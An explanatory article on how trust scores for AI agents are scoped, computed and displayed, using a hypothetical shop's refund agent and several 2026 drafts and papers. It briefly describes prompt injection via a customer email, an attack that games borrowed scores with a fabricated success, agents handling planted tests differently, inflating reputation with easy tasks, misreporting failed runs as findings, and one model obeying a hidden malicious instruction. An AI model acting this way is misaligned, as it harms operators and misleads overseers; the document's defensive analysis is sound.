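# Dynamic trust scores for AI agents and how to make them readable to people

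## What a trust score for an AI agent is

A trust score for an AI agent is a rating of how reliably the agent has behaved, meant to help decide what it may do without asking permission. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions such as sending messages, changing records or paying out money, whereas a plain chatbot only replies. An agent's operator is the person or organisation that runs it and is responsible for it. A score is dynamic if it changes as the agent's record grows, unlike a certificate or test result, which stays fixed once issued.

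The language model inside an agent produces only text. The operator's software gives the model a list of tools with a description of each. When the model outputs a request to use one, the software carries out the request on a real system and returns the result to the model, which then produces the next step. A payment provider, for example, receives the request from the software, not the model, and accepts it because it comes with a credential. The credential is a key or signed token that identifies the caller and determines what the caller may do.

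A hypothetical shop has a support agent with three tools: one looks up orders, one drafts replies for staff to send, and one issues refunds. (All figures for the shop are illustrative.) A lookup changes nothing and staff can discard a bad draft, but the shop may never recover a refund sent to the wrong person. The agent received its credential for the payment system on the day it went live. If the operator switches to a new model in the third month and the agent starts refunding orders that arrived on time, the bad refunds will carry the same credential as the good ones.

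Sato (2026), in *Progressive Trust (PT) for Agentic AI Governance Systems*, compares two imagined agents. One went live yesterday, while the other has completed 200 sessions over three months, in which it reached its goals, asked for help at sensible moments and rarely had to undo its own decisions. Both hold identical credentials from the same person, so the authorisation system cannot tell them apart. Sato expects that an agent whose work deteriorates will keep its authority until someone happens to review it, and that an agent that works well will stay under the tight limits a cautious issuer set at the start. An operator can withdraw or reissue a credential at any time, but the credential contains no information that would give them a reason to do so.

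Sato's text is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can write and submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. The IETF gives such drafts no formal status and attributes the opinions in them only to their authors. The Internet-Drafts on agent trust discussed here and below are all individual proposals. Sato's is marked "Standards Track" at the top because it is intended to become a standard.

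### Trust, reputation, permission, identity and confidence

Someone who says "we trust this agent" may mean that it has a good record, that it has access, that somebody has verified who owns it, or that it sounded confident. A score that combines these meanings is hard to act on.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, defines trust as a delegator's degree of belief that an agent can carry out a task within its explicit constraints and in line with the intent behind them. The delegator is whoever hands over the task, which in the shop is the manager of the support desk. The paper distinguishes trust, which is private and depends on context, from reputation, which is the public, verifiable history of an agent's reliability. Each delegator sets a threshold for trust, and an agent with an excellent reputation can still fall short of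 it when the stakes are high. If 300 shops use the same support agent and publish their results, those results are its reputation and are the same for every reader. The manager still has to judge whether the agent should refund $400 on its own in this particular shop, which has had trouble with fraudulent claims.

The DeepMind account uses the word "trust" for both the belief and the threshold, but a designer does better to keep the two separate. The belief should change with the evidence about the agent, while the threshold should depend on how bad a mistake would be. The manager might therefore accept a fairly sloppy record for drafts but want a nearly spotless one for refunds. A trust score estimates the belief, so refining it won't settle where the threshold should be.

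A permission is an enforced rule about what an agent may do, and it applies regardless of what anyone believes about the agent. If the payment system caps the agent's refunds at $50, a request for $60 fails even if the agent has a perfect trust score. But a request can satisfy every permission and still be wrong. Tomašev and colleagues cite the confused deputy problem from computer security, in which an attacker tricks a program into misusing access it legitimately holds. For example, a customer's email might instruct the support agent to send a refund to a stranger's card. If the agent complies, the shop loses the money even though the credential is valid and the amount is under the cap. Opinions differ on how much a score should affect permissions. Sato requires a person to approve any increase in authority, while Tomašev and colleagues would let a high enough reputation score open up routine,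 reversible work by default.

A trust score is also different from verified identity. *AGTP Trust and Verification Specification* (Hood, 2026), a draft that accompanies a proposed protocol for agents called AGTP, gives each agent both a tier and a score. The tier records how strongly someone has verified the agent's identity. Tier 1 agents have passed a cryptographic check at registration, such as proof that the registrant controls the internet domain it claims. Tier 2 agents have only declared which organisation they belong to, and Tier 3 agents are experimental and stay in development environments. The score is an assessment of the agent's behaviour, given as a number from 0 to 1, and it changes independently of the tier. In Hood's examples, a Tier 1 agent with a poor record has a score of 0.30, and a Tier 2 agent with a strong record has a score of 0.85.

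Identity can still affect the score, even though it is supposed to describe conduct. Hood's ingredients for the score include "provenance", which covers the method of identity verification, and the draft advises letting a low provenance value pull down the whole score, however good the other values are.

An agent's stated confidence, such as 95% that a customer is owed a refund, is also evidence, but it is fairly weak because current models tend to be overconfident even when they have the facts wrong, as Tomašev and colleagues note. Sato's system logs the confidence the agent states before each action, compares it with whether the policy rules allowed the action, and scores the match, so an agent that is often sure and often refused scores badly. A refund can be within the rules and still go to someone who was owed nothing, so this score measures how well the agent anticipates the rules and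 is a weaker measure of whether the agent is less confident when it is wrong.

### Trust scores before AI agents

Researchers were expressing trust numerically decades before AI agents were built on language models. *Formalising Trust as a Computational Concept* (Marsh, 1994), a doctoral thesis at the University of Stirling, set out to give artificial agents a way of deciding when to cooperate with one another. It defines three kinds of trust. Basic trust, written Tₓ, is agent x's general disposition to trust, based on all its past experience. General trust, Tₓ(y), is x's trust in one other agent y. Situational trust, Tₓ(y, α), is x's trust in y in a particular situation α, and it matters most for decisions. In Marsh's example, one would trust a brother to drive to the airport but not to fly the plane. Adding an index for time gives Tₓ(y, α)ᵗ, so anyone writing the full expression must specify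 who trusts whom, in what situation and when.

In this scheme, a person cooperates when situational trust exceeds a threshold. The threshold is separate from the trust itself, and it varies between people and, for the same person, with circumstances.

Marsh's scale runs from −1, complete distrust, up to but not including +1. It excludes +1 because absolute trust would mean that x had stopped considering the evidence, and Marsh did not count blind trust as trust. Zero may mean that x has never met y, that x is indifferent, or that y once had a good name and then behaved badly. The neutral point on Hood's scale is 0.50, the value for an agent with too little history to judge, but 0.50 on Marsh's scale is a good deal of trust. Readers therefore need to be told which value means "don't know". It would also help to tell them separately how much evidence there is, since a long mixed record and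 no record at all can produce the same score.

Marsh treated trust values as subjective, as one agent's private estimate of how another would behave. In network security, organisations needed numbers they could base access decisions on. Under a principle called zero trust, a system evaluates every request before granting access and doesn't trust a request more because it comes from inside the company network. *Zero Trust Architecture* (SP 800-207), guidance published in 2020 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls the process that grants or denies access the "trust algorithm". Its inputs include the request, what the organisation knows about the requester and the device, the resource's requirements, and current threat intelligence.

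NIST distinguishes two ways of combining these inputs. A criteria-based algorithm has a list of conditions for each resource and grants access only if the request meets all of them. For a refund, the shop might require that the order exists, that the amount is under $50 and that the agent is running an approved version. A score-based algorithm weights the inputs, adds them up into a confidence level and compares the result with a threshold set for that resource. If the thresholds were 0.6 for lookups and 0.9 for refunds, an agent at 0.8 could look up orders but not issue refunds. The score-based method adapts more readily to changing evidence, but it lets a strong input make up for a weak one, which the criteria-based method never does.

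The guidance also distinguishes algorithms that treat each request in isolation from those that take recent history into account, and NIST prefers the latter where the infrastructure permits. If a human resources employee who normally opens 20 to 30 personnel records a day opens more than 100, this would trigger an alert only if the system keeps a record of earlier days. NIST's *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture*, a later practice guide, describes example set-ups that organisations may adopt voluntarily.

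However, the borrowed design uses history mainly to detect changes in behavior, which are a sign of a stolen account or an insider attack. A support agent that has refunded the wrong customers at a steady rate since its first day shows no such change, so catching it requires someone to record whether the refunds were right.

### What a bare 0.87 leaves out

Suppose the manager's screen shows only a trust score of 0.87 for the support agent. The same number appears in two of the works above. Tomašev and colleagues use it in an example report as the quality score of a single finished sub-task. Sato uses it in one example as the self-assessment score, which measures how well declared confidence matches outcomes. On Hood's scale, 0.87 would fall between neutral and maximum trust, and Hood leaves the meaning of values in between to the policy of whoever uses the score.

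Fixing the definition is not enough either. Let the score be the share of the agent's last 1,000 actions that staff judged correct, and compare two agents with these illustrative records:

| Correct actions | Lookups (of 800) | Drafts (of 150) | Refunds (of 50) | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 700 | 120 | 50 | 870 | 0.87 |
| Agent B | 740 | 130 | 0 | 870 | 0.87 |

Agents A and B have the same total score, even though A has made every refund correctly and B has made every one wrong. B is slightly better at everything else, including lookups, and there are so many lookups that this small advantage offsets its wrong refunds in the total.

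Hood calls a score field without defined semantics "operationally useless" because a system that receives the score cannot distinguish a carefully computed value from a made-up one. The system also cannot tell whether it should fetch a newer value, or confirm that the number it received is the one the issuer computed. Hood proposes a fixed range, a required timestamp, an issuer's signature over the score and timestamp together, and an optional breakdown of the score into its components.

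Those remedies address forgery and staleness, but they do little to clarify what a score means, because the draft leaves the computation to each issuer and accepts that two issuers may score the same agent differently. Hood defends this by analogy with credit bureaus, whose formulas are also proprietary. But a lender knows that a credit score is about whether the borrower is likely to repay. A signed and freshly dated 0.87 for an agent isn't tied to any such event, so the manager with Agent B would learn only that the number is genuine.

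A useful score tells its reader what the agent is trusted to do, on what evidence, as of when, and with what consequence. The table shows what goes wrong when a score omits the first of these. Hood warns against scores that mainly reflect compliance with the issuer's own policies, since an issuer's approval of an agent is not the same as good behaviour. The draft treats a score without a timestamp as no score. Hood deliberately leaves the consequences open, which is reasonable for a protocol that many organisations might share, but a shop with one support agent has to decide them itself.

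A full answer for that agent might read as follows, again with illustrative figures. The score covers refunds of up to $50 for late deliveries. Between 1 September and 30 November, staff checked 420 of these refunds and agreed with 412, or 98%. The model version now in use handled all 420. The agent therefore issues these refunds without asking for approval, and passes larger refunds and refunds for any other reason to a person. The manager can question any part of this, such as how staff picked the 420.

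## Choosing the scope a score applies to

The 98% in that answer holds only for refunds of up to $50 for late deliveries, issued by one version of the agent. These conditions are part of the score's scope, which covers the actions, data, limits and agent version the score applies to, as well as the agent's environment. Results from outside the scope do not count toward the score, and the score is not direct evidence of how the agent behaves there. A permission has the same kind of scope. An operator who wants to base a permission on a score has to check that the two scopes match, because a good record on refunds of up to $50, for example, does not support a permission to issue $400 refunds.

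The type of action is usually the first thing to settle, and a tool's name is often too coarse to identify it. The shop's agent uses one tool for every refund, but a claim about a late parcel requires it to compare two dates, while a claim about a damaged one may require it to interpret a photograph. Actions also differ in how much harm a mistake can do. Tomašev and colleagues list reversibility among the characteristics that should affect how someone delegates a task, and they contrast drafting an email with sending one to an outsider. "Handles email" would be a poor scope because it covers both.

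A score's scope also needs to specify which data and resources it covers. Tomašev and colleagues suggest permissions as narrow as read-only access to particular rows of a database, and a score can be limited in the same way. Misreading a delivery date gives a customer a wrong answer, but opening the wrong customer's payment history causes a privacy breach for the shop, even though both actions are lookups.

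A value limit should specify what it applies to. If the only limit is $50 per refund, the agent can settle an $80 claim with two $40 refunds, so the shop may also want limits per order and per day. Large claims may also differ in kind from small ones, for example because they attract more fraud. In that case, the agent's record on small claims is weak evidence of how well it will handle large ones.

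The environment includes the systems the agent works in and the people it deals with. In a test copy of the shop, nobody falsely claims that a parcel is missing unless a tester thinks to try it. The same agent may also do worse in a shop that sells furniture than in one that sells books.

The agent version covers the model, the prompt and the tools, since a change to any of them can change behaviour. The model's name alone does not identify an agent. *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* (Xia and Wang, 2026) analyses published results for 14 agents on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated everyday apps. The best agent on Venmo payments and the best on Spotify tasks both ran on the model GPT-4o, but they had different scaffolds, the software around the model that organises its planning and tool calls.

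For the shop's refund score, these choices might look as follows (the entries are illustrative):

| Part of the scope | Covered by the score | Not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Refunds for late delivery | Refunds for damage, store credit |
| Data | Order and delivery records | Payment history, other customers' orders |
| Value | Up to $50 per order | A second refund that takes the order over $50 |
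| Environment | The live shop, domestic orders | The test system, orders from abroad |
| Agent version | The current model, prompt and tools | The same model with a new prompt |

### How a pooled score misleads

Suppose the agent handles 950 order lookups and 50 refunds in a month, and that 948 of the lookups and 38 of the refunds succeed. The overall success rate is 98.6%, but the rate is 99.8% for lookups and only 76% for refunds, so almost one refund in four is wrong. A manager who sees only the overall rate may trust the agent to issue refunds based on a record that consists mostly of lookups.

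The lookups outweigh the refunds here, as they did for Agents A and B. If all 50 refunds had failed, the manager would still have seen 94.8%.

A pooled rate can also change while the agent's behaviour stays the same. If the next month brings 800 lookups and 200 refunds, and the agent succeeds at each as often as before, its overall rate drops to about 95%. The manager might look for a fault in the agent when only the mix of tasks has changed. In an open market, where agents can choose their tasks, they can exploit this effect. Tomašev and colleagues warn that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks.

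Differences this large also occur in practice. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's coding agents completed, on their own, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. By type of task, the rate was 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them, and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. These three figures may not cover the same set of tasks as the 46%, but they vary enough that the average is a poor guide to any of them. A score scoped only by resource would miss the 44-point gap between monitoring training runs and launching them, because both involve the same resource.

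Broader categories hide some of this variation. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports OpenAI's estimates by area of work between August and October as 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. An operator who split the record only into these areas would see no rate as low as 25% or as high as 79%.

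OpenAI's overall rate for two-to-four-hour tasks had been 23% in March. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), the company cautioned that part of the rise since then may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. Narrower scopes reduce this problem but do not remove it. Even within "refunds for late delivery", support staff may give the agent the clear cases and keep the awkward ones, so its rate would describe only the clear cases.

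Pooling fails more completely when the records measure different things. The ERC-8004 protocol uses blockchains to keep public registries of AI agents and of feedback about them. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected the feedback on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. A reviewer enters a number and a free-text tag for what it measures, which may be a rating, a percentage of uptime, a response time or revenue in dollars. On one of the blockchains, Base, 764 entries were above 100, and 730 of those were revenue figures, which cannot be meaningfully averaged with ratings out of 100.

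Xiong and colleagues found that scores with the same tag can still use different scales. On Ethereum, the 19 entries tagged "review" had a median of 4 and an upper quartile of 86, apparently because some reviewers marked out of 5 and others out of 100. Whoever defines a scope must therefore specify which outcome it counts. For the shop, a successful refund should mean that staff agree the customer was owed that amount. If it means that the payment system returned no error, the success rate will be close to 100% whoever receives the money.

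### Records that keep trust tied to its scope

Tomašev and colleagues propose replacing the single reputation score with "a portfolio of signed, context-specific credentials". Each credential is a statement, signed by its issuer, that an agent has a particular skill or is competent in a particular field. Someone who needs a legal document translated could search for agents with a legal translation credential from a reputable issuer. An agent that took only easy jobs would collect credentials only for those jobs.

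With the portfolio, the issuers have to choose the scope. If one of them offers a signed credential for "customer service", it again groups lookups with refunds. A buyer would need to see what the issuer tested as well as the credential's name.

*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) offers a more explicit format. It proposes a general architecture for systems of agents, in which trust "can differ by capability, data class, region, and requested side effect". A capability is a named kind of work, and a provider is whatever carries it out, such as an agent, an ordinary program or a person. A provider might be trusted to summarise public documents, for instance, but not to process regulated customer data or make financial transactions.

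One example trust record covers a provider that summarises customer cases. It names the provider and the capability, gives a trust level (here "high"), and lists the evidence for that level, the restrictions on it and when it expires. The restrictions limit the provider to confidential data and forbid it to change any records, so the "high" rating does not support letting the provider edit a case. Because the rating expires, someone has to review the evidence again.

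The weak part of the example is its evidence, which is a signed software image, an attestation of the system it runs on, and 30 days of service-level history. The first two show which software is running and where. Service-level history usually covers speed and availability, so a provider could have all three and still write bad summaries. An equivalent record for the shop's agent should list the refunds that staff checked and how many were right. The signed image may not identify the agent version either, because an operator can often change a prompt or a remotely hosted model without changing the image.

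Sharma and Shah point out that two providers can advertise the same capability but mean different things by "case". Similarly, one shop's "refund" may include store credit and another's may not, so a score from the first shop would describe different work from what the second does. Sharma and Shah's architecture is still a design, and they present no large-scale test of it.

### The cost of narrow scopes

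Every split leaves less data in each group. If the shop divides its 50 refunds by three reasons and two bands of value, each group has about eight refunds, and one more mistake lowers a group's success rate by about 12 points. A split is worth this loss of precision only if the agent's performance really differs enough between the groups.

Xia and Wang measured the benefit of splitting agents' records by app on AppWorld, where 14 agents had each attempted the same 168 tasks across seven apps. Sending every task to the agent with the best overall record gives a success rate of 48.8%, while sending each task to the agent with the best record in that app gives 54.2%. Choosing the best agent for each task with perfect hindsight would give 79.8%, so splitting by app captures only about a sixth of the possible gain. Some of that sixth may be luck, because Xia and Wang chose the best agent for each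 app from the same results they used to measure the benefit. The agents also ran on models from around 2024, and today's agents may differ from one another more or less than those did.

On a harder set of 380 tasks, splitting by app gained only 0.01 on a graded score from 0 to 1, compared with 0.04 on the first set. Choosing the best agent for each task in hindsight would still have gained 0.25, so the agents did differ from task to task, but knowing the app did little to predict those differences. A shop could make a similar mistake by splitting refunds by product category when the agent's success depends on the reason for the claim. It makes sense to check a sample before fixing the boundaries, and to split only where success rates differ or where a mistake would do much more harm.

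When a scope is worth having but holds few cases, its score can borrow from a broader one:

score = (m·μ + s) / (m + n)

Here n is the number of cases in the narrow scope, s is the number that succeeded, μ is the success rate in the broader scope, and m is the weight given to that rate, expressed as a number of cases. The effect is the same as if the agent had started with m imaginary refunds, of which a share μ had gone well. Statisticians call this shrinkage, and Xia and Wang trace their version of it to work from the 1960s and 1970s on combining sparse estimates.

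Suppose 95% of the agent's refunds succeed across the other shops that use it, and the shop gives that figure a weight of 10. Then μ = 0.95 and m = 10, and the 38 successes in 50 refunds give (9.5 + 38) / 60 = 0.79. The table applies the same μ and m to records of different lengths:

| Refunds checked (n) | Successful (s) | The shop's own rate | Score with borrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none | 0.95 |
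| 2 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| 50 | 38 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| 500 | 380 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

Borrowing stops two early cases from producing a score of 0 or 1, and it has less effect as the shop's own record grows. But two failures in two cases and 38 successes in 50 both give a score of 0.79, which is another reason to show the number of cases next to the score.

The right weight depends on how well the broader scope predicts the narrow one. In the standard model for this formula, shops' success rates vary around μ with a variance of μ(1 − μ)/(m + 1), so a weight of m = 10 fits if the standard deviation between shops is about 6.6 percentage points. The weight should be larger if the shops are more alike than that and smaller if they vary more.

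### When borrowing is unsafe

Borrowing may not be justified in the example above. This shop's own rate is 19 points below the average of the others, nearly three of those standard deviations, and chance in a sample of 50 is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The shop has had trouble with fraudulent claims, which may make its refunds harder to judge than refunds elsewhere. If so, the borrowed record comes from easier work, and the score of 0.79 is too high. When the direct evidence clearly disagrees with the broader rate, the operator should reduce m or stop borrowing.

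Letting the weight of the other work grow with its volume is also risky. In Xia and Wang's estimator, each case from a related skill counts as a fixed fraction of a direct case, and they settle on 0.1. In the shop example, the 950 database lookups would count as 95 refunds and raise the agent's refund score by 16 points, to (94.8 + 38) / (95 + 50), or 0.92.

Xia and Wang found in simulations that borrowing evidence between uncorrelated skills led to slightly worse choices of agent than not borrowing at all. They got better results by borrowing only where agents that did well at one skill also tended to do well at the other. A shop with a single agent cannot measure that correlation from its own records, so it would need results from several agents or shops.

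The most dangerous case is an agent with no direct record. When n and s are both zero, m cancels out of the formula and the score equals μ, however small the weight. Xia and Wang showed how an attacker could exploit this by adding a simulated agent to the AppWorld pool with a perfect record at note-taking and no record at phone tasks. The two skills were strongly correlated among the honest agents (0.86), so borrowing between them looked legitimate. After a single fabricated success at note-taking, the system sent the phone tasks to the attacker. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap in competence between the chosen agent and the best available one rose from 0 to 0.94.

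Limiting the number of borrowed cases had no effect on the attack. Borrowing only between correlated skills also had no effect, because these skills were correlated. The attack failed once the system stopped borrowing for agents that had not attempted at least one phone task. An attacker can still get around this rule by first attempting and failing a few phone tasks, so the rule limits the damage but does not eliminate it.

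The same thing can happen in the shop without an attacker. A new agent version with a month of good lookups and no refunds could start with an excellent refund score. Requiring one direct case would not help much, since with the values above, an agent that got its only refund wrong would still score 9.5 / 11, or 0.86. The shop would do better to require a few dozen checked refunds before using the score to allow any unsupervised payment. Until then, the borrowed score can help the manager decide which agent to try out under supervision.

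### Testing the edge of a declared scope

An agent may not keep to its written scope. Sharma and Shah acknowledge that their safeguards depend on providers declaring the side effects of their actions, and that catching undeclared side effects requires other means. Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026) describes one such means, an open-source tool called AgentTrust. The tool generates test requests from the agent card, a description of an agent's skills that other agents use to decide whether to send it work. It then checks whether the agent stays within the skills declared on the card.

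Red Hat's example is a weather agent whose card declares one skill, looking up current conditions in cities. AgentTrust sends it three kinds of request:

- Requests inside the scope, such as a question about the weather in Paris, which the agent should answer.
- Requests well outside it, such as scheduling a meeting for tomorrow, which the agent should refuse.
- Near misses, such as how much snow Boston got last winter. This sounds like a weather question, but it asks for a historical total, and the card promises only current conditions.

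A language model rates each reply for compliance from 0 to 1. Where AgentTrust has access to the agent's logs, it also checks which tools the agent called, because an agent can call a tool it never declared and then politely refuse the request. A single call to an undeclared tool in any test sets the agent's whole trust score to zero. An agent that uses a declared tool for a request outside its scope loses half its score for that request. If it answers a question about today's weather from the model's memory without calling the weather tool, it scores zero for that reply. AgentTrust leaves out tests in which a tool broke down, since these reflect the backend and not the agent.

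Red Hat reports that violations cluster among near misses, which are requests that share vocabulary with the agent's real skill. A question about the UV index, for example, is close enough to weather that a weather agent may try to answer it. The post omits violation rates and the number of agents tested, so the finding supports concentrating tests on near misses but can't be used to predict how often an agent will go outside its scope. For the shop's agent, a near miss might be a request to refund the delivery fee on a parcel that arrived on time but in a torn box. A request to change a supplier's bank details would be well outside the scope, and probably easier for the agent to recognise.

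The method has limits that would matter to the shop. The language model that rates the replies may share the agent's blind spots, as Red Hat notes. AgentTrust sends single messages, whereas a customer who wants an undeserved refund may argue over several. It also learns which tools are normal from the requests inside the scope, but this works less well for an agent with dozens of tools, some rarely used. The shop would also have to run the refund tests against a copy of its payment system, because every failed test on the real one would pay out money.

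AgentTrust measures whether an agent keeps to its declared work, not how well it does that work. An agent that refuses everything except late-delivery claims could pass most of these tests even if it misjudged a quarter of those claims. The manager therefore also needs to see the rate of correct refunds separately.

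## Collecting evidence and computing the score

To measure the rate of correct refunds, someone has to check whether the customers were entitled to the money. The shop can also use evidence that is easier to collect, such as actions its rules blocked, proposals staff rejected, refunds someone later reversed, and tests with known answers. Each of these misses some kinds of failure, so most designs combine several, but combining them carelessly can hide what the evidence showed.

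### What each kind of evidence misses

A verified outcome is a result that someone has compared with what should have happened. Checking takes time, so staff will check only some of the refunds, and which ones they choose affects the score. If they check only refunds that customers complain about, they will find underpayments but miss overpayments. A random sample avoids this bias.

Checkers also make mistakes. The Decoder's *500 investment bankers review AI outputs and find none ready* describes a benchmark of 100 junior investment banking tasks. Two human reviewers agreed with each other 84.6% of the time, and an AI grader agreed with human reviewers 88.2% of the time. A delivery date is easier to check than a financial model, but claims about damage may be similarly open to disagreement. The shop can measure how often its checkers disagree by having two people check the same few dozen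 refunds separately.

Faulty answer keys can distort other measurements too. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents built on 15 models, partly on simulated airline customer service. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the team kept only the other 26. On those, the agents' stated confidence matched their results better, because faulty keys no longer marked confident, correct agents as wrong.

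Whoever checks the work also needs a pass mark. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI and graded the results by the standards Epoch applies to its employees. The two best models met 65% of the criteria on average, but Hong and colleagues count a 65% result as a failure, because a person would still have to find and fix the mistakes. If the shop gave partial credit for tone to a draft reply that promised the wrong amount, the score would overstate how many drafts staff could send.

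Blocked actions are easy to collect, since the software that enforces the rules can log them. A $60 refund request that fails against a $50 cap shows that the agent tried to exceed its limits, and the shop loses no money. But the log misses bad actions that the rules allow, such as a $40 refund for a parcel that arrived on time. The count also depends on the rules. If the shop lowers the cap to $30, the software will block more requests even though the agent behaves as before.

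An override is a person's rejection or correction of something the agent proposed or did. *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, a design from Amazon Web Services, caps the agent's safety measurement based on how often operators reject its proposals. If they reject 30%, safety cannot exceed 70 out of 100. Overrides exist only where a person reviews the work, so once small refunds no longer need approval, they stop providing this evidence. A low override rate is also ambiguous, because it can mean either that the agent makes few mistakes or that reviewers approve its work without reading it.

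A reversal happens when the agent or a member of staff later undoes an action. Reversals show errors that got past every earlier check, but only the ones somebody noticed, and few customers will report a refund they should not have received. Some reversals are not the agent's fault. For example, the courier might correct a delivery record a week after the agent relied on it.

In a known-answer test, the operator plants a case whose correct handling is known. AWS calls these cases honeypots and mixes them into a small share of live traffic. Its software checks whether the agent called the expected tools in the expected order and avoided the forbidden ones. It ignores the wording of replies, which varies from run to run. In the shop, a planted claim about a parcel that arrived on time should lead to an order lookup and no refund. These tests work even when nobody complains, but they cover only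 the failures the designer imagined. A check on the sequence of tools would not catch a refund of the wrong amount. An agent that can tell planted cases from real ones may also handle them differently.

### Why the agent's own confidence is weak evidence

The operator can also ask the agent how confident it is. Confidence is calibrated if it matches the success rate, so that tasks with a stated confidence of 80% succeed 80% of the time. It discriminates if it is higher for tasks that succeed than for tasks that fail. An agent that gets 76% of refunds right and always states 76% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help staff choose which refunds to check.

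Rabanser and colleagues asked agents to rate their confidence after finishing each task. Calibration had improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination had generally improved on the customer service tasks but not on GAIA, a set of research and web-browsing tasks, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. A shop that sent only low-confidence refunds to staff would therefore need to test whether those refunds were more likely to be wrong.

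An agent can also carry a mistake in its work into its account of that work. In one of the Epoch tasks, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget (the limit on how much text they could produce) too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Asking it how confident it was in that finding would probably not have exposed the error.

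Asking a model to compare its work with someone else's does not solve the problem either. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six newer models on Epoch's tasks and found that none met the employee standard, and that models preferred their own output to better human work. If the shop's agent chose between its own draft and an experienced colleague's, its choice would be poor evidence of which was better. A second copy of the same model may have the same preference, so it is not an independent checker.

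### Why an average needs a floor

AWS computes a score from 0 to 100 over the agent's last 50 actions, using five measurements on the same scale:

score = 0.25 × accuracy + 0.20 × safety + 0.20 × consistency + 0.20 × compliance + 0.15 × efficiency

Accuracy measures how well completed tasks match the expected outcomes. Safety measures whether the agent respects boundaries, uses permitted tools and detects hostile content. Consistency is high when the agent's pattern of tool use stays stable. Compliance measures whether the agent reasons before acting and follows guardrails, and efficiency falls when it retries needlessly.

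If an agent scores 30 on safety and 95 on everything else, its overall score is 0.80 × 95 + 0.20 × 30 = 82, which is within AWS's "trusted" band of 71 to 90. Even a safety score of zero would give 76, which is still in that band.

AWS prevents this with a floor, a minimum for one measurement that good results on the others cannot offset. When safety falls below its floor, the agent loses permissions regardless of its total score. AWS does not suggest a value for the floor, so each operator has to choose one.

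The shop would need a floor on accuracy as well as safety, and AWS doesn't set one. With accuracy at 30 and everything else at 95, the score is 79, which is also "trusted". A $40 refund to the wrong customer is a failure of accuracy, but it may use a permitted tool, stay under the cap and follow a plausible chain of reasoning, so a safety floor would not stop an agent that makes many such mistakes.

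A floor can still fail if the score it applies to is an average. If safety were the share of actions that respected the agent's limits, one serious violation in 50 actions would leave it at 98. Some events should therefore have consequences regardless of the average. AWS demotes an agent as soon as it detects an injection, which is an instruction hidden in the material the agent reads. The shop could likewise demote its agent for any refund to a card that does not match the order.

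Nag, Sachita and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAudit*, use a cap for the same purpose. Their framework, developed in an internship programme at India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, examines the record of a finished task and gives ten scores from 0 to 100. The weights are:

- 0.15 each for instruction integrity (whether the prompt the model received still matched the user's intent) and for the correctness of what the tools returned
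- 0.10 each for planning, choice of tools, the arguments passed to them, and alignment, which concerns the model's reasoning about harmful requests
- 0.08 each for memory, security and tool faithfulness (whether the final reply matches what the tools returned)
- 0.06 for execution integrity, or how closely the run followed the expected path

An agent that scores zero for security and 100 for everything else would average 92. To prevent this, Nag and colleagues cap the total at 30 if the score for security, tool faithfulness or execution integrity is 29.9 or below.

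The cap can make the total drop sharply after a tiny change in one score. With every other score at 100, a security score of 30 gives a total of 94.4, while 29.9 gives 30. Some of these scores depend on a language model's judgment, which can vary between runs, so a meaningless difference could move the total by 64 points. Naming the failed measurement beside the total would at least help readers see why the total fell.

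The choice of triggers for the cap is also debatable. A low execution integrity score triggers it, even though this component has the lowest weight because, according to the paper, an unexpected route is not an outright failure. Instruction integrity is not a trigger, although a score near zero means an injected prompt succeeded, and such a run would still score 85 if no other score fell.

Nag and colleagues ran each of five models once on each of nine tasks. In one task, an email contained a hidden malicious instruction. AgentAudit gave GPT-5's run a score of 30 and labelled it "safe by incompetence", meaning that the model avoided the attack only because it failed at the task. Claude Sonnet 5's run scored 91 but was labelled "unsafe compliance", meaning that the model carried out the malicious instruction. Either the label or the score must be misleading, and a manager who saw only the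 score would prefer the agent that had reportedly carried out the attack.

Claude Sonnet 5 also had the highest average, 95.1 against 80.6 for GPT-5, and it was the judge for all the runs. Nag and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation. *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations* had already described models' bias toward their own output in experiments where GPT-4 and two weaker models scored summaries written by themselves and by others. The ranking of the five models is weak evidence because there was only one run per task and the judge was one of the models being ranked. Using a judge from a different developer, and comparing some of its verdicts with those of people, would have made the evidence stronger.

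### Keeping the scores separate

The Progressive Trust draft avoids most of this by keeping five separate scores. Sato argues that an overconfident agent that reaches its goals needs a different response from a well-calibrated one that often has to undo its work. Each score runs from 0 to 1, starts at 0.5, and drifts back toward 0.5 when new evidence stops arriving. In the table below, an escalation is a decision that the agent hands to a person.

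| Score | Default weight | What raises it | What lowers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | 0.30 | High confidence in an action that policy permits | High confidence in an action that policy refuses |
| Judgment | 0.25 | An escalation after which a person approves the action, redirects the agent or stops the session | An escalation approved in under 30 seconds, or an urgent one that nobody answers |
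| Effectiveness | 0.20 | A session that reaches its declared goal | A session that ends in a policy violation or loss of authority |
| Precision | 0.15 | Few reversals of the agent's own actions | A reversal rate approaching 5% |
| Adaptability | 0.10 | A successful new attempt after a refusal | Repeating a refused action without change |

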